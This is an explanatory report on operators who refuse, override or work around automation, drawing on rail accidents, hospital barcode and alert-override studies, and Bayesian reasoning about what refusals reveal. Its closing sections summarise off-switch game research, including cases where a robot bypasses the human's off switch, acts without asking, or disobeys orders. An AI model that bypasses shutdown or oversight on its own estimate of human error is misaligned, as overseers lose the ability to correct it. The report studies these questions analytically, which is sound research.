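# Operator disuse and workarounds as evidence of misaligned automation

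## What disuse, overrides and workarounds are

People who work with automated systems often decline to use them as intended. They switch off alarms, reject recommendations, go back to working by hand, or work around machines meant to control what they do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, mostly call this behaviour disuse. It can be a bad habit, but it can also be an early sign that the system does not suit the work, because the person refusing it often has the closest view of what it does.

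A railway accident shows how hard it can be to tell whether a disabled alarm reflects a reckless operator or a badly designed alarm. On 4 January 1987, three Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and sixteen people died. The leading locomotive had a cab whistle that should have sounded when the signals became more restrictive. Someone had wrapped it in duct tape, and investigators found that nobody could have heard it over the engine, even at idle. Nobody established who taped it or when. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), the paper that gave the field its vocabulary, cites this accident and describes operators who ignore or physically disable alarms after too many false ones. The Conrail crew had been smoking cannabis and had skipped a test that would have exposed the tape, which suggests recklessness.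 The whistle's design may also have been a factor, because these whistles were notoriously loud and irritating, and someone had muffled one with a rag before an earlier accident in Wyoming.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley use four terms to describe how people deal with automation. Use is when the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. The operator is the person who does the work with the system and can accept, change or refuse what it does. Misuse is overreliance, where the operator relies on the system more than its performance warrants and stops checking it. In flight simulations they review, people who monitored the engines manually caught over 70% of malfunctions, but far fewer when an automated system did the monitoring and they had other tasks. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they say its most common cause is frequent false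 alarms.

Unlike the other categories, abuse is committed by designers and managers rather than operators. They automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, so the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over. One of the paper's examples is a sensor that blocks certain pilot actions until it registers weight on the aircraft's wheels. If the sensor fails, it blocks those actions when the pilot needs them. Another is a transit authority's policy of refusing its train operators manual control in bad weather, which contributed to a collision. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse leads to both misuse and disuse, so an investigator may trace an operator's refusal to use automation to a decision someone else made years earlier.

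To call something disuse in this sense is already to say that the operator was wrong. "Underuse" implies a right amount of use, and the operator fell short of it. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, spell this out: a rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings larger gains or smaller losses, and disuse is the failure to rely on it in that situation. A study of software that marks suspected undersea threats for a human observer, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, turns the idea into a pair of formulas:

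disuse = 100% − (correct cues accepted ÷ correct cues seen)

misuse = incorrect cues accepted ÷ incorrect cues seen

An observer who accepts 30 of 40 correct cues has a disuse rate of 25%. Rejecting an incorrect cue does not count as disuse, so the experimenter needs to know which cues were correct to calculate the rate.

Disuse in the strict sense does occur in experiments where the correct answers are known. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each, roughly half of them containing a camouflaged soldier. The students gave their own answer first, then saw the answer of a computer program called the "contrast detector". At the end they chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct answer on ten random slides. Of the students who had learned that the program had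 done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Researchers later called this preference for human judgement over a better-performing algorithm "algorithm aversion".

In a companion experiment, the students saw the program's answer before giving their own. They erred on 27% of the slides that the program got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which the researchers count as more misuse than disuse, the reverse of the other experiment's result. The contrast is only suggestive, because one experiment recorded a single choice about payment and the other recorded errors slide by slide. Still, it makes it hard to treat disuse as a fixed trait of the person.

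*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found underreliance more common than overreliance across studies of people working with AI. The paper also warns that laboratory studies often give artificial tasks to crowdworkers who don't know the subject, and that such studies reveal little about how experts fit AI into work they know well. The review's finding is therefore weak evidence about train drivers or nurses.

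*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both to "inappropriate" decisions by operators, who may not notice that they have a choice or may misjudge the value of each option. This is consistent with the definition, but it is a poor place to start an investigation, because someone who has found only a taped whistle does not yet know whether the decision was inappropriate. A neutral word such as "refusal" is better at that stage, since it covers every way of declining to use automation and leaves open who was right.

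### Reliance that matches what the system can do

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, centre their account on appropriate reliance, meaning reliance that matches the system's real capability. Their example of relying too much is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. As an example of relying too little, they cite the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. The mill example assumes that the controllers could have delivered those benefits, which is what an investigator would want to find out.

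Lee and See explain reliance largely through trust, but they distinguish the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for current AI systems, and adds the wish to avoid risk to the reasons that reliance may not match trust. So a mill operator who runs the process by hand may still trust the controller, and an observer who sees only the manual operation has to infer whether the operator does.

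Trust can also fail to match a system's capability in more than one way. Calibration, in Lee and See's terms, is how well the overall level of trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an operator trusts a controller that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time, resolution is poor. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function instead of the whole system. A mill operator with highly specific trust might leave the controller on during steady running and take over whenever the grade of paper changes. This may be the best way to use the controller, even though it could look like half-hearted adoption in a usage log.

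Researchers who study AI advice have since tightened the standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system does not meet this standard, however good the results, because that person is merely complying. If a system gets 950 of 1,000 recommendations right, perfect reliance includes rejecting the other 50, so it would be slightly worrying if a workplace had no refusals at all.

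But it would be unfair to hold every operator to that standard. An operator who knows nothing beyond what the system knows can't pick out the 50, and would probably do best to accept everything. The stricter definition makes sense for operators who have some way to tell cases apart, such as a view of the machine or long experience with the same kind of case.

### What makes automation misaligned

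In this report, automation is misaligned when its goal, information or working limits do not fit the work, even if it does what its makers built it to do.

The system may have the wrong goal. Dispatch software that minimises driving distance, for example, will send a repair crew to the nearest fault while a hospital further away waits for power. The system may also lack information, as when a maintenance schedule based on running hours takes no account of a bearing that an operator heard grinding that morning. Or people may run it outside the conditions it was designed for, for instance by keeping trains under automatic control on icy rails when the braking program assumes dry ones. These misfits can occur even when designers are careful. In *Making Automation Work*, Greengard quotes Donald Norman, a computer scientist who writes about design, as saying that they arise because designers act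 on incomplete information and do not anticipate how people will use what they build.

An unreliable system falls short of its own specification, whereas a misaligned system can meet its specification in full. Unreliability includes a sensor breaking, a program crashing or a detector missing what it was built to detect. A rough test is whether the operator would still object if the system were repaired perfectly. Even if the dispatch software never crashed again, the hospital would still be waiting. There is a similar distinction among alarms. A false alarm is given when the condition is absent, while *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes a nuisance alarm as one that annoys because it takes no account of context. The distinction matters in practice because maintenance fixes unreliability but not misalignment.

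AI researchers use "alignment" in a related but narrower sense. They usually mean that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and much of their concern is that training may produce a model with goals nobody chose. The dispatch software comes close to being misaligned in this sense, since its designers gave it the wrong target. But AI researchers would more often class failures caused by missing information or unfamiliar conditions as problems of capability or robustness. The workplace sense covers these failures too, and it implies nothing about whether the system has aims of its own.

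### Override, workaround and abandonment

An override is an operator's decision to reject or replace one output or action of the system, such as a dose or a route. The operator makes it on the spot, it affects only that output or action, and the system keeps running. An override usually leaves a record if the designers provided a button or field for it.

A workaround is an informal way to get work done that bypasses the system or gives it whatever input it requires. One operator may devise it and a whole shift may adopt it. People tend to keep quiet about workarounds, and the system's logs may look normal while one is in use. The tape on the Conrail whistle was a workaround, and it could have stayed there for many journeys.

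Abandonment is the lasting withdrawal of a system from a task. Management normally makes a dated decision to abandon a system, but when operators abandon one, the only sign may be an account that nobody logs in to any more. Abandonment can overlap with overrides, since an operator who has overridden every recommendation for six months has effectively abandoned the system.

Even a clear record that automation was switched off may not show who switched it off or whether they meant to. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* collects drivers' accounts of partially automated cars. In some of them, the car ended the automated driving itself because the driver had stopped paying attention. In others, drivers who kept their hands on the wheel to show that they were attentive applied slightly too much force and accidentally switched the system off. Counting every disengagement as a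 refusal would therefore include drivers who wanted the automation to stay on.

### Two opposite errors

An operator's refusal to use automation can stem from a fault in the system, a bias in the operator, or an incentive to refuse however good the system is. Interpreting a refusal means working out which of these explains it.

One mistake is to blame workers for a bad system. Managers see low use, conclude that staff are resisting change, and respond with training or discipline. If the system was misaligned, the misfit remains, and the people who had been correcting for it have now been told to stop. The transit policy against manual control had much the same effect, since operators could no longer refuse automatic control in the weather where refusing might have helped.

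The other error is to blame a good system for workers' habits. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air-safety slides, argues that in many cases human distrust causes deaths. One of its two case studies is the long delay in introducing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which steers an aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent.

Whether wrongly refusing a good system is less harmful than wrongly trusting a bad one depends on what the worker falls back on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that refusing is the less harmful mistake for ASHAs, community health workers in India, who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer still follows the existing standard of care, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. That seems right for ASHAs, who can rely on their training, supervisors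 and peers. Other workplaces may have a weaker fallback. When the whistle on the Conrail locomotives was taped, the fallback was a brakeman, who did not call out the signal the engineer missed, although that was his job.

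## Finding and counting refusals

No single source shows every kind of refusal, so investigators usually have to combine several. Much of the best evidence on how to do this comes from hospitals, where software logs a lot of the work and researchers have spent hundreds of hours watching nurses and doctors use the software.

### System logs

A log covers every shift and usually shows who overrode the system and when. Many systems also prompt for a reason, but the recorded reasons can be incomplete. At two Saudi hospitals where staff overrode 95% of about 4.4 million medication alerts, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no documented reason for 37.7% of the overrides. Records can also be inconsistent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) checked 65 overrides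 by hand and found 88% agreement, with mismatches because some alerts did not appear in the patients' charts. Logs also omit most of the circumstances of an override. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* lists noise, interruptions and time pressure among the influences on clinicians that its log data could not capture.

The comments people type when they override an alert can be more useful than a count of overrides. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, examined 120 alert rules that had each drawn at least ten comments at a Boston hospital group. They found that 62 were broken, meaning they had fired at least once against their own stated logic, and another 13 needed improvement. One rule advised doctors to prescribe a beta blocker, a common heart drug, to patients already taking carvedilol, because the rule did not count carvedilol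 as a beta blocker. "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" one user replied. The hospitals kept such comments for audit, and a student researcher noticed only by chance how angry they were.

When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often users commented on them, the ranking was slightly worse than chance at identifying faulty rules. Ranking them by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, compared with about 12 expected from a random order.

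Workarounds are harder to find in a log. If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode taped to a door frame, the log shows a correct scan of that patient.

### What nurses did with barcode scanners

That example comes from Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), who studied a bedside safety check in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. The nurse scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software alerts the nurse if they don't match the prescription. The nurse can override the alert, or go ahead without a scan, by entering a reason.

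The researchers worked at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 and used five methods. They made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses as they gave out medicines. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists and managers, and took part in staff meetings about the system. At one hospital they joined a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process and lists the ways each step could go wrong. The team listed 202 failures, 92 of them involving the barcode system. The researchers also analysed a month of override logs from four of the hospitals and used the results to guide further observations and interviews.

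They catalogued 15 types of workaround. Seven omit a step, for example when a nurse gives a medicine without scanning it, or when a second nurse confirms a high-risk drug without looking at it. In one, the nurse does the steps in the wrong order and records a dose as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven involve steps the hospital had not authorised. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts and door frames or wore them on their belts. They carried scanned medicines for several patients at once, scanned one packet repeatedly instead of scanning each packet in a dose, and muted alarms that might wake people.

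The logs provided evidence on only three of the 15 types: skipping the patient scan, skipping the medicine scan, and recording a full dose after giving part of one. Observation provided evidence on 13, all except doctors not reviewing the list of current medicines and nurses not checking new orders before giving a drug. Both are failures to look at something, which a bystander can easily overlook. The researchers learned of them through interviews, meetings and the failure analysis.

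Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes. Eleven concerned the technology, such as dead batteries and carts too big for patients' rooms. Twelve were organisational, such as the pharmacy sending a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg dose. Three concerned the task, two the patient (who might be asleep or combative) and three the surroundings. Some barcodes would not scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. Most workarounds had several possible causes, and giving a medicine without scanning it had 19. The researchers judged none of the workarounds malicious. The equipment has changed since then, but *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025) still reports missing or unusable barcodes, poor connections and technology that doesn't fit the work well.

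In the month of logs, nurses overrode the medicine check in 31,772 of 307,698 administrations, or 10.3%. They overrode the patient check on 6,035 of 142,203 occasions, or 4.2%. For about three quarters of the medicine overrides, the only reason logged was that the barcode would not scan, so it is unclear from the logs whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault. The researchers warn that these figures do not measure how common workarounds were.

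### Watching, asking and looking for traces

Estimating how common workarounds are requires watching a large sample of the work. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues did this at four Dutch hospitals for *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020). Three pharmacy students, who had trained for the job and passed an examination, accompanied 272 nurses on their rounds. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's written procedures. They found at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%).

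That is about six times the 10.3% in the American logs. The hospitals and years differ, and the Dutch definition of a workaround is much wider than an override, so the gap does not measure how much the logs miss. But a manager who saw only a 10% override rate could easily believe that nurses were following the procedure nine times out of ten.

Observation is slow and expensive, and it will usually miss rare events. People may also behave more carefully while someone is watching. Koppel and colleagues expected nurses to be more compliant when observed. If they were, workarounds were probably more common than the researchers saw.

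Interviews can supply the reason for a refusal, which an observer often has to guess. But people leave out whatever has come to seem normal. Some workarounds in the barcode study may already have become accepted "best practices", so a nurse would have little reason to mention them as exceptions.

Anonymous surveys reach more people and make it safer to admit to workarounds, which is why researchers have used them to ask about bypassed machine guards. But anonymous answers are difficult to match to a particular event or its outcome, and respondents still have to recognise what they do as a deviation. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error, and a nurse who does this could honestly answer on a survey that she had made none.

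Physical traces of a workaround can be found without anyone's cooperation. A barcode on a door frame remains after the shift ends, as does a paper copy of an electronic record, which some of the nurses in *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) used to give out medicines. Like the tape on the Conrail whistle, these traces are good evidence that a workaround exists, but poor evidence of who uses it or how often.

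### Problems that operators fix and never report

Investigators may not be able to rely on operators to tell someone when a system gets in their way. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, found that nurses seldom do. They watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, of which 166 were obstacles to the work, such as missing supplies or information, and 28 were errors.

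For 93% of the obstacles, nurses did just enough to continue caring for the patient and took the matter no further. The researchers counted any behaviour that drew someone's attention to the problem, but only 7% of responses did so. When one night nurse ran out of clean linen, she took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and nobody had a reason to find out why hers had run out.

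The nurses had little spare time and lost about 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to failures of this kind. Many took pride in coping, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. One said colleagues used to suggest changes, but nobody seemed to listen and "now no one bothers trying".

Most of these failures had little to do with automation, but a workaround can also keep a problem with automation from being reported. A nurse who keeps a spare barcode on her cart can get on with her work, but the people who could replace the unreadable wristbands don't hear about them. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that when managers hear of no failures, it is more likely that the managers are not present or receptive enough than that there are no failures. A lack of complaints from operators is therefore weak evidence that a system suits the work.

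### How the denominator changes the rate

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions when an override was possible. People often divide by something else, which can change the rate a great deal.

Suppose ten doctors see 500 patients in a week and receive 200 alerts. Two of the doctors work in a specialty that triggers many alerts, and each receives 60 and overrides 54. The other eight each receive ten and override two. Together, the ten doctors override 124 alerts, which concern only 50 patients because one patient can trigger several alerts.

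| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per alert | 124 overrides ÷ 200 alerts | 62% |
| Per case | 50 patients with an override ÷ 500 patients | 10% |
| Per worker | (2 × 90% + 8 × 20%) ÷ 10 doctors | 34% |

All three figures are correct. The first describes what happens to an alert, the second how often a patient's care involves an override, and the third how the average doctor responds. A manager who saw only the 62% might send all ten doctors for training, even though eight of them accept most of their alerts and the other two may be receiving alerts that don't suit their specialty.

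In real logs, a few people can also account for a large share of the overrides. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function. But 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the rest averaged 70%.

The barcode system's override rate could be 10.3% of medicine administrations or, by a rough calculation, 95% of overrides and heeded alerts combined. The month of logs contained about 37,800 overrides. In a later year, the four hospitals recorded 23,828 mismatch alerts that apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, or about 2,000 a month. Dividing the overrides by the sum of these two monthly figures gives 95%. That rate would be misleading to publish, because most of the overrides concerned barcodes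 that would not scan rather than mismatch alerts.

The numerator of an override rate can also mislead. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, overrides made up 59.6% of responses. In 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Counting these as postponements would lower the override rate to about 7%.

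### Why a high rate does not show who is at fault

Prescribers often override medication alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports a higher rate for drug allergy alerts, with prescribers overriding 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023.

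These rates alone don't prove that the alerts are useless or that doctors are careless, because the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied even more than the rates did, from 29.4% to 100%. In one study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77.4% of drug allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Someone who saw only the override rates would have had no reason to respond to the two differently, although the allergy alerts probably needed redesign and the kidney overrides were putting patients at risk.

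The chart review *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that 28 of 382 sampled alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure does not describe alerts in general. When so few alerts are relevant, a high override rate may reflect good judgement.

### What to record with each refusal

To learn more than the refusal rate, an investigator needs details about each refusal. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's decision, the action taken, the clinician's identity, the setting and the later outcome. The paper proposes using overrides as training data for medical AI, but a similar record would help an investigator in a warehouse or a control room.

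The task needs to be specific enough to separate cases like the allergy and kidney alerts. The operator's experience matters because two people can reject the same recommendation for different reasons. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a nurse practitioner agrees that a heart drug is the recommended treatment but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a specialist. An experienced doctor might refuse the same drug because of a blood test result. The stated reason helps distinguish these refusals, especially if operators can write it in their own words as well as pick from a menu.

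The alternative action shows whether the operator replaced, postponed or dropped the recommendation. With the blood pressure alert, it would show whether the doctor actually repeated the measurement.

The outcome is the hardest item to collect, because it may come weeks later and in a different database, but it is worth the trouble. The Dutch observers recorded mistakes as well as workarounds, so van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) could compare the two in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. They found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround. This does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a rushed nurse may be prone to both. Workload belongs in the record too, because in the later analysis by van der Veen and colleagues,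 the odds of a workaround were more than five times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse.

### Fear of punishment

A record this detailed could also be used against operators, and those who expect that will stop supplying it. They may choose the safest reason on the menu, or replace a visible override with a workaround that leaves no entry. Amy Edmondson, one of the two researchers who studied nurses' unreported problems, also compared detected error rates in eight hospital units. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the punitive units treated mistakes in a way that left one nurse feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad". A low error count from such a unit could mean that people were hiding mistakes.

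Aviation has some rough numbers, though they count reports of safety incidents, not refusals. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007) to reveal the contents of such reports, and by 1998 it was receiving half as many as in 1996. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, and Moxon reports in FlightGlobal that controllers then filed 50% fewer reports.

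Denmark changed its law in 2001. Reporting became mandatory, but the authorities could no longer disclose the reports or use them to prosecute people. After two years, Denmark told ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that reporting had clearly improved. An employer who offers operators similar protection should expect the number of recorded refusals to rise at first, even if nobody is refusing more often.

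## How much a refusal reveals about the system

An override can be evidence that an output was faulty, but even a detailed record of the override does not settle the question. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the worker overrides faulty outputs than sound ones. If the worker overrides both equally often, an override gives no information about whether the output was faulty.

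### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. If F means that an output is faulty, S that it is sound and O that the worker overrode it, then

P(F given O) = P(O given F) × P(F) ÷ [P(O given F) × P(F) + P(O given S) × P(S)]

Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs are faulty, and that a skilled worker overrides 70% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the worker overrides 70 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so 61% of the overridden outputs are faulty. A novice who overrides 40% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones makes 40 correct overrides and 180 mistaken ones, so only 18% of the outputs the novice overrides are faulty. Yet the novice's override rate is almost twice the skilled worker's (22% against 11.5%). A manager who searched for faulty systems by override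 rate alone would start with the novice's overrides, even though they are weaker evidence of faults.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the override, the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The override multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the worker overrides faulty outputs divided by the rate for sound ones. The ratio is 14 for the skilled worker and 2 for the novice, so the odds become 14 to 9 and 2 to 9. A bias against algorithms lowers the ratio because it makes the worker override more sound outputs. An investigator has to check whether real workers override faulty outputs more often than sound ones.

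The result also depends on how often the system fails. If only 1% of outputs are faulty, an output that the same skilled worker overrides has a 12% chance of being faulty. The worker's judgement is as good as before, but there are now so many sound outputs that wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produces more mistaken overrides than correct ones. So if most overrides of a very reliable system are wrong, that does not prove the workers are biased.

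Acceptance is also evidence, though usually weaker. In the original example, acceptance by the skilled worker lowers the probability that an output is faulty from 10% to 3.4%, while acceptance by the novice lowers it only to 7.7%.

### Ten workers who share a rumour

If ten novices override the same output after each judging it separately, their likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability that the output is faulty is 99%. But if one novice judged it and the other nine copied the decision, the ratio stays at 2 and the probability at 18%, because the nine would have copied the override whether or not the output was faulty.

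Even a small chance of a rumour can make overrides almost useless as evidence of a fault. If ten novices judge a faulty output separately, all ten will override it only about once in 9,500 times. If there is also a 1% chance that a rumour leads all ten to override the output whether or not it is faulty, ten overrides are far more likely to come from the rumour than from separate judgements. The probability of a fault is then about 10%, the same as before the overrides.

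The rumour may be true. If it began with a mechanic who found a cracked sensor, it deserves as much weight as that one finding, however many workers repeat it. An investigator can therefore learn more by asking each worker what they saw before they heard anyone else's opinion than by counting how many workers object.

### The off-switch game

A designer deciding when a system should wait for a person who might refuse must again consider how reliably refusals indicate faults. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game between a human and a robot to study this decision. The robot has one action available and aims to get the best result for the human. She knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values.

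1. The robot chooses whether to act at once, bypassing the off switch, to switch itself off, or to announce the action and wait.
2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. Both receive the same payoff, which is the action's worth to the human if it goes ahead and zero if it does not.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

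| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 8 − 12e |

Waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 4 more than acting, because she refuses exactly when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the action might be good or bad. Even if the robot were 99% sure that the action was worth +10, and it would otherwise be worth −20, acting would yield 9.7 on average and waiting 9.9.

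The advantage of waiting shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If her error rate, e, is 1/10, waiting yields 6.8. At e = 1/3 it yields 4, the same as acting, and beyond that point a robot that maximises expected value bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the conclusion is reliable only if the estimate of e is accurate. The transit policy against manual control in bad weather was in effect based on a high estimate of e for the train operators.

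The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the human's skill. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), which is less than 10 if the human ever makes mistakes. A robot that is certain of its objective therefore has no reason to wait for an imperfect human, even if its certainty is unfounded. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the human.

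### Humans of limited rationality

A single error rate doesn't distinguish between blocking good actions and letting bad ones through. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a more general formula that allows different rates for these two errors and any beliefs about the actions' worth. In the example above, if the human blocks good actions with probability g and lets bad ones through with probability b, waiting is worth 8 − 8g − 4b. Waiting is therefore worth 4 if the human catches every bad action but blocks half of the good ones, the same as if the human approved everything.

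Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had instead assumed that people err less when more is at stake. In their version, the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and β measures how erratic the human is. With β = 10, she wrongly blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but lets the −20 action through only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, and its advantage lasts until β reaches about 19. The assumption seems reasonable for a choice between a small benefit and an obvious disaster. It seems less safe where a large hazard is hard to see.

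When the robot's beliefs about the action's worth follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope is how fast the human's probability of approval rises with the action's worth, and a correction means she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's refusals are related to the action's worth. The second term is what it would lose if its off switch were triggered at random. Without uncertainty, σ² is zero and only the loss remains.

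*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a robot that has to infer a human's preferences from her choices. In the running example, a cook compares risottos with different amounts of butter and may choose at random between two that taste almost alike. The robot then proposes a recipe and decides whether to use it, keep the old one or ask her. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never asked, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also find that if asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the human is perfectly rational.

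They object to Wängberg and colleagues' approach because it represents an irrational human as someone trying to get the worst result, which is an odd description of a person. The calculation still works when there are only two options, because anyone who doesn't pick the better one picks the worse one. But the approach doesn't explain why the person errs or help predict whether she would err again.

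### When the human cannot see the fault

These versions of the game assume that the human knows what the action is worth, even if she sometimes chooses badly. But in many workplaces the system has information that the operator lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may then do better by acting without waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational.

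In one example, an assistant has code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for 1.0 gains 3 on a 1.0 machine and loses 1 on a 2.0 machine, where it fails harmlessly. Code for 2.0 gains 5 on a 2.0 machine and loses 5 on a 1.0 machine, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. When the assistant always asks, the human sometimes mistakenly refuses code that would have worked, even though she reasons perfectly from what she knows.

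Garber and colleagues prove that when the human has more information, the best policy can have the assistant ask less often. More information never lowers the best achievable payoff.

Missing information also limits what an investigator can infer when an operator doesn't refuse. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many steps. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. She puts the probability of a hazard like this at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would agree if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead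 without asking.

The operator would have behaved the same way if the bracket had been sound, so by Bayes' rule the lack of an override leaves the probability of a hazard at 30%. Tong shows that the outcome changes if both sides treat a question from the robot as a credible warning. The operator would then stop the retrieval, and her refusal would depend on information the robot had given her.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

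A refusal may also show that the system's range of possible goals leaves out something people care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers people's preferences from their orders and may disobey. When people sometimes give bad orders, this robot can do better than one that always obeys, provided its list of what people care about is complete. If the list is missing something, the robot disobeys more than it should.

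Milli and colleagues studied a robot that assumes a person has whichever preferences make their orders most probable. They show that it should follow nearly every first order, because almost any single order fits some set of preferences. If the robot calculates that it should disobey first orders, its list of what the person might care about is probably incomplete.

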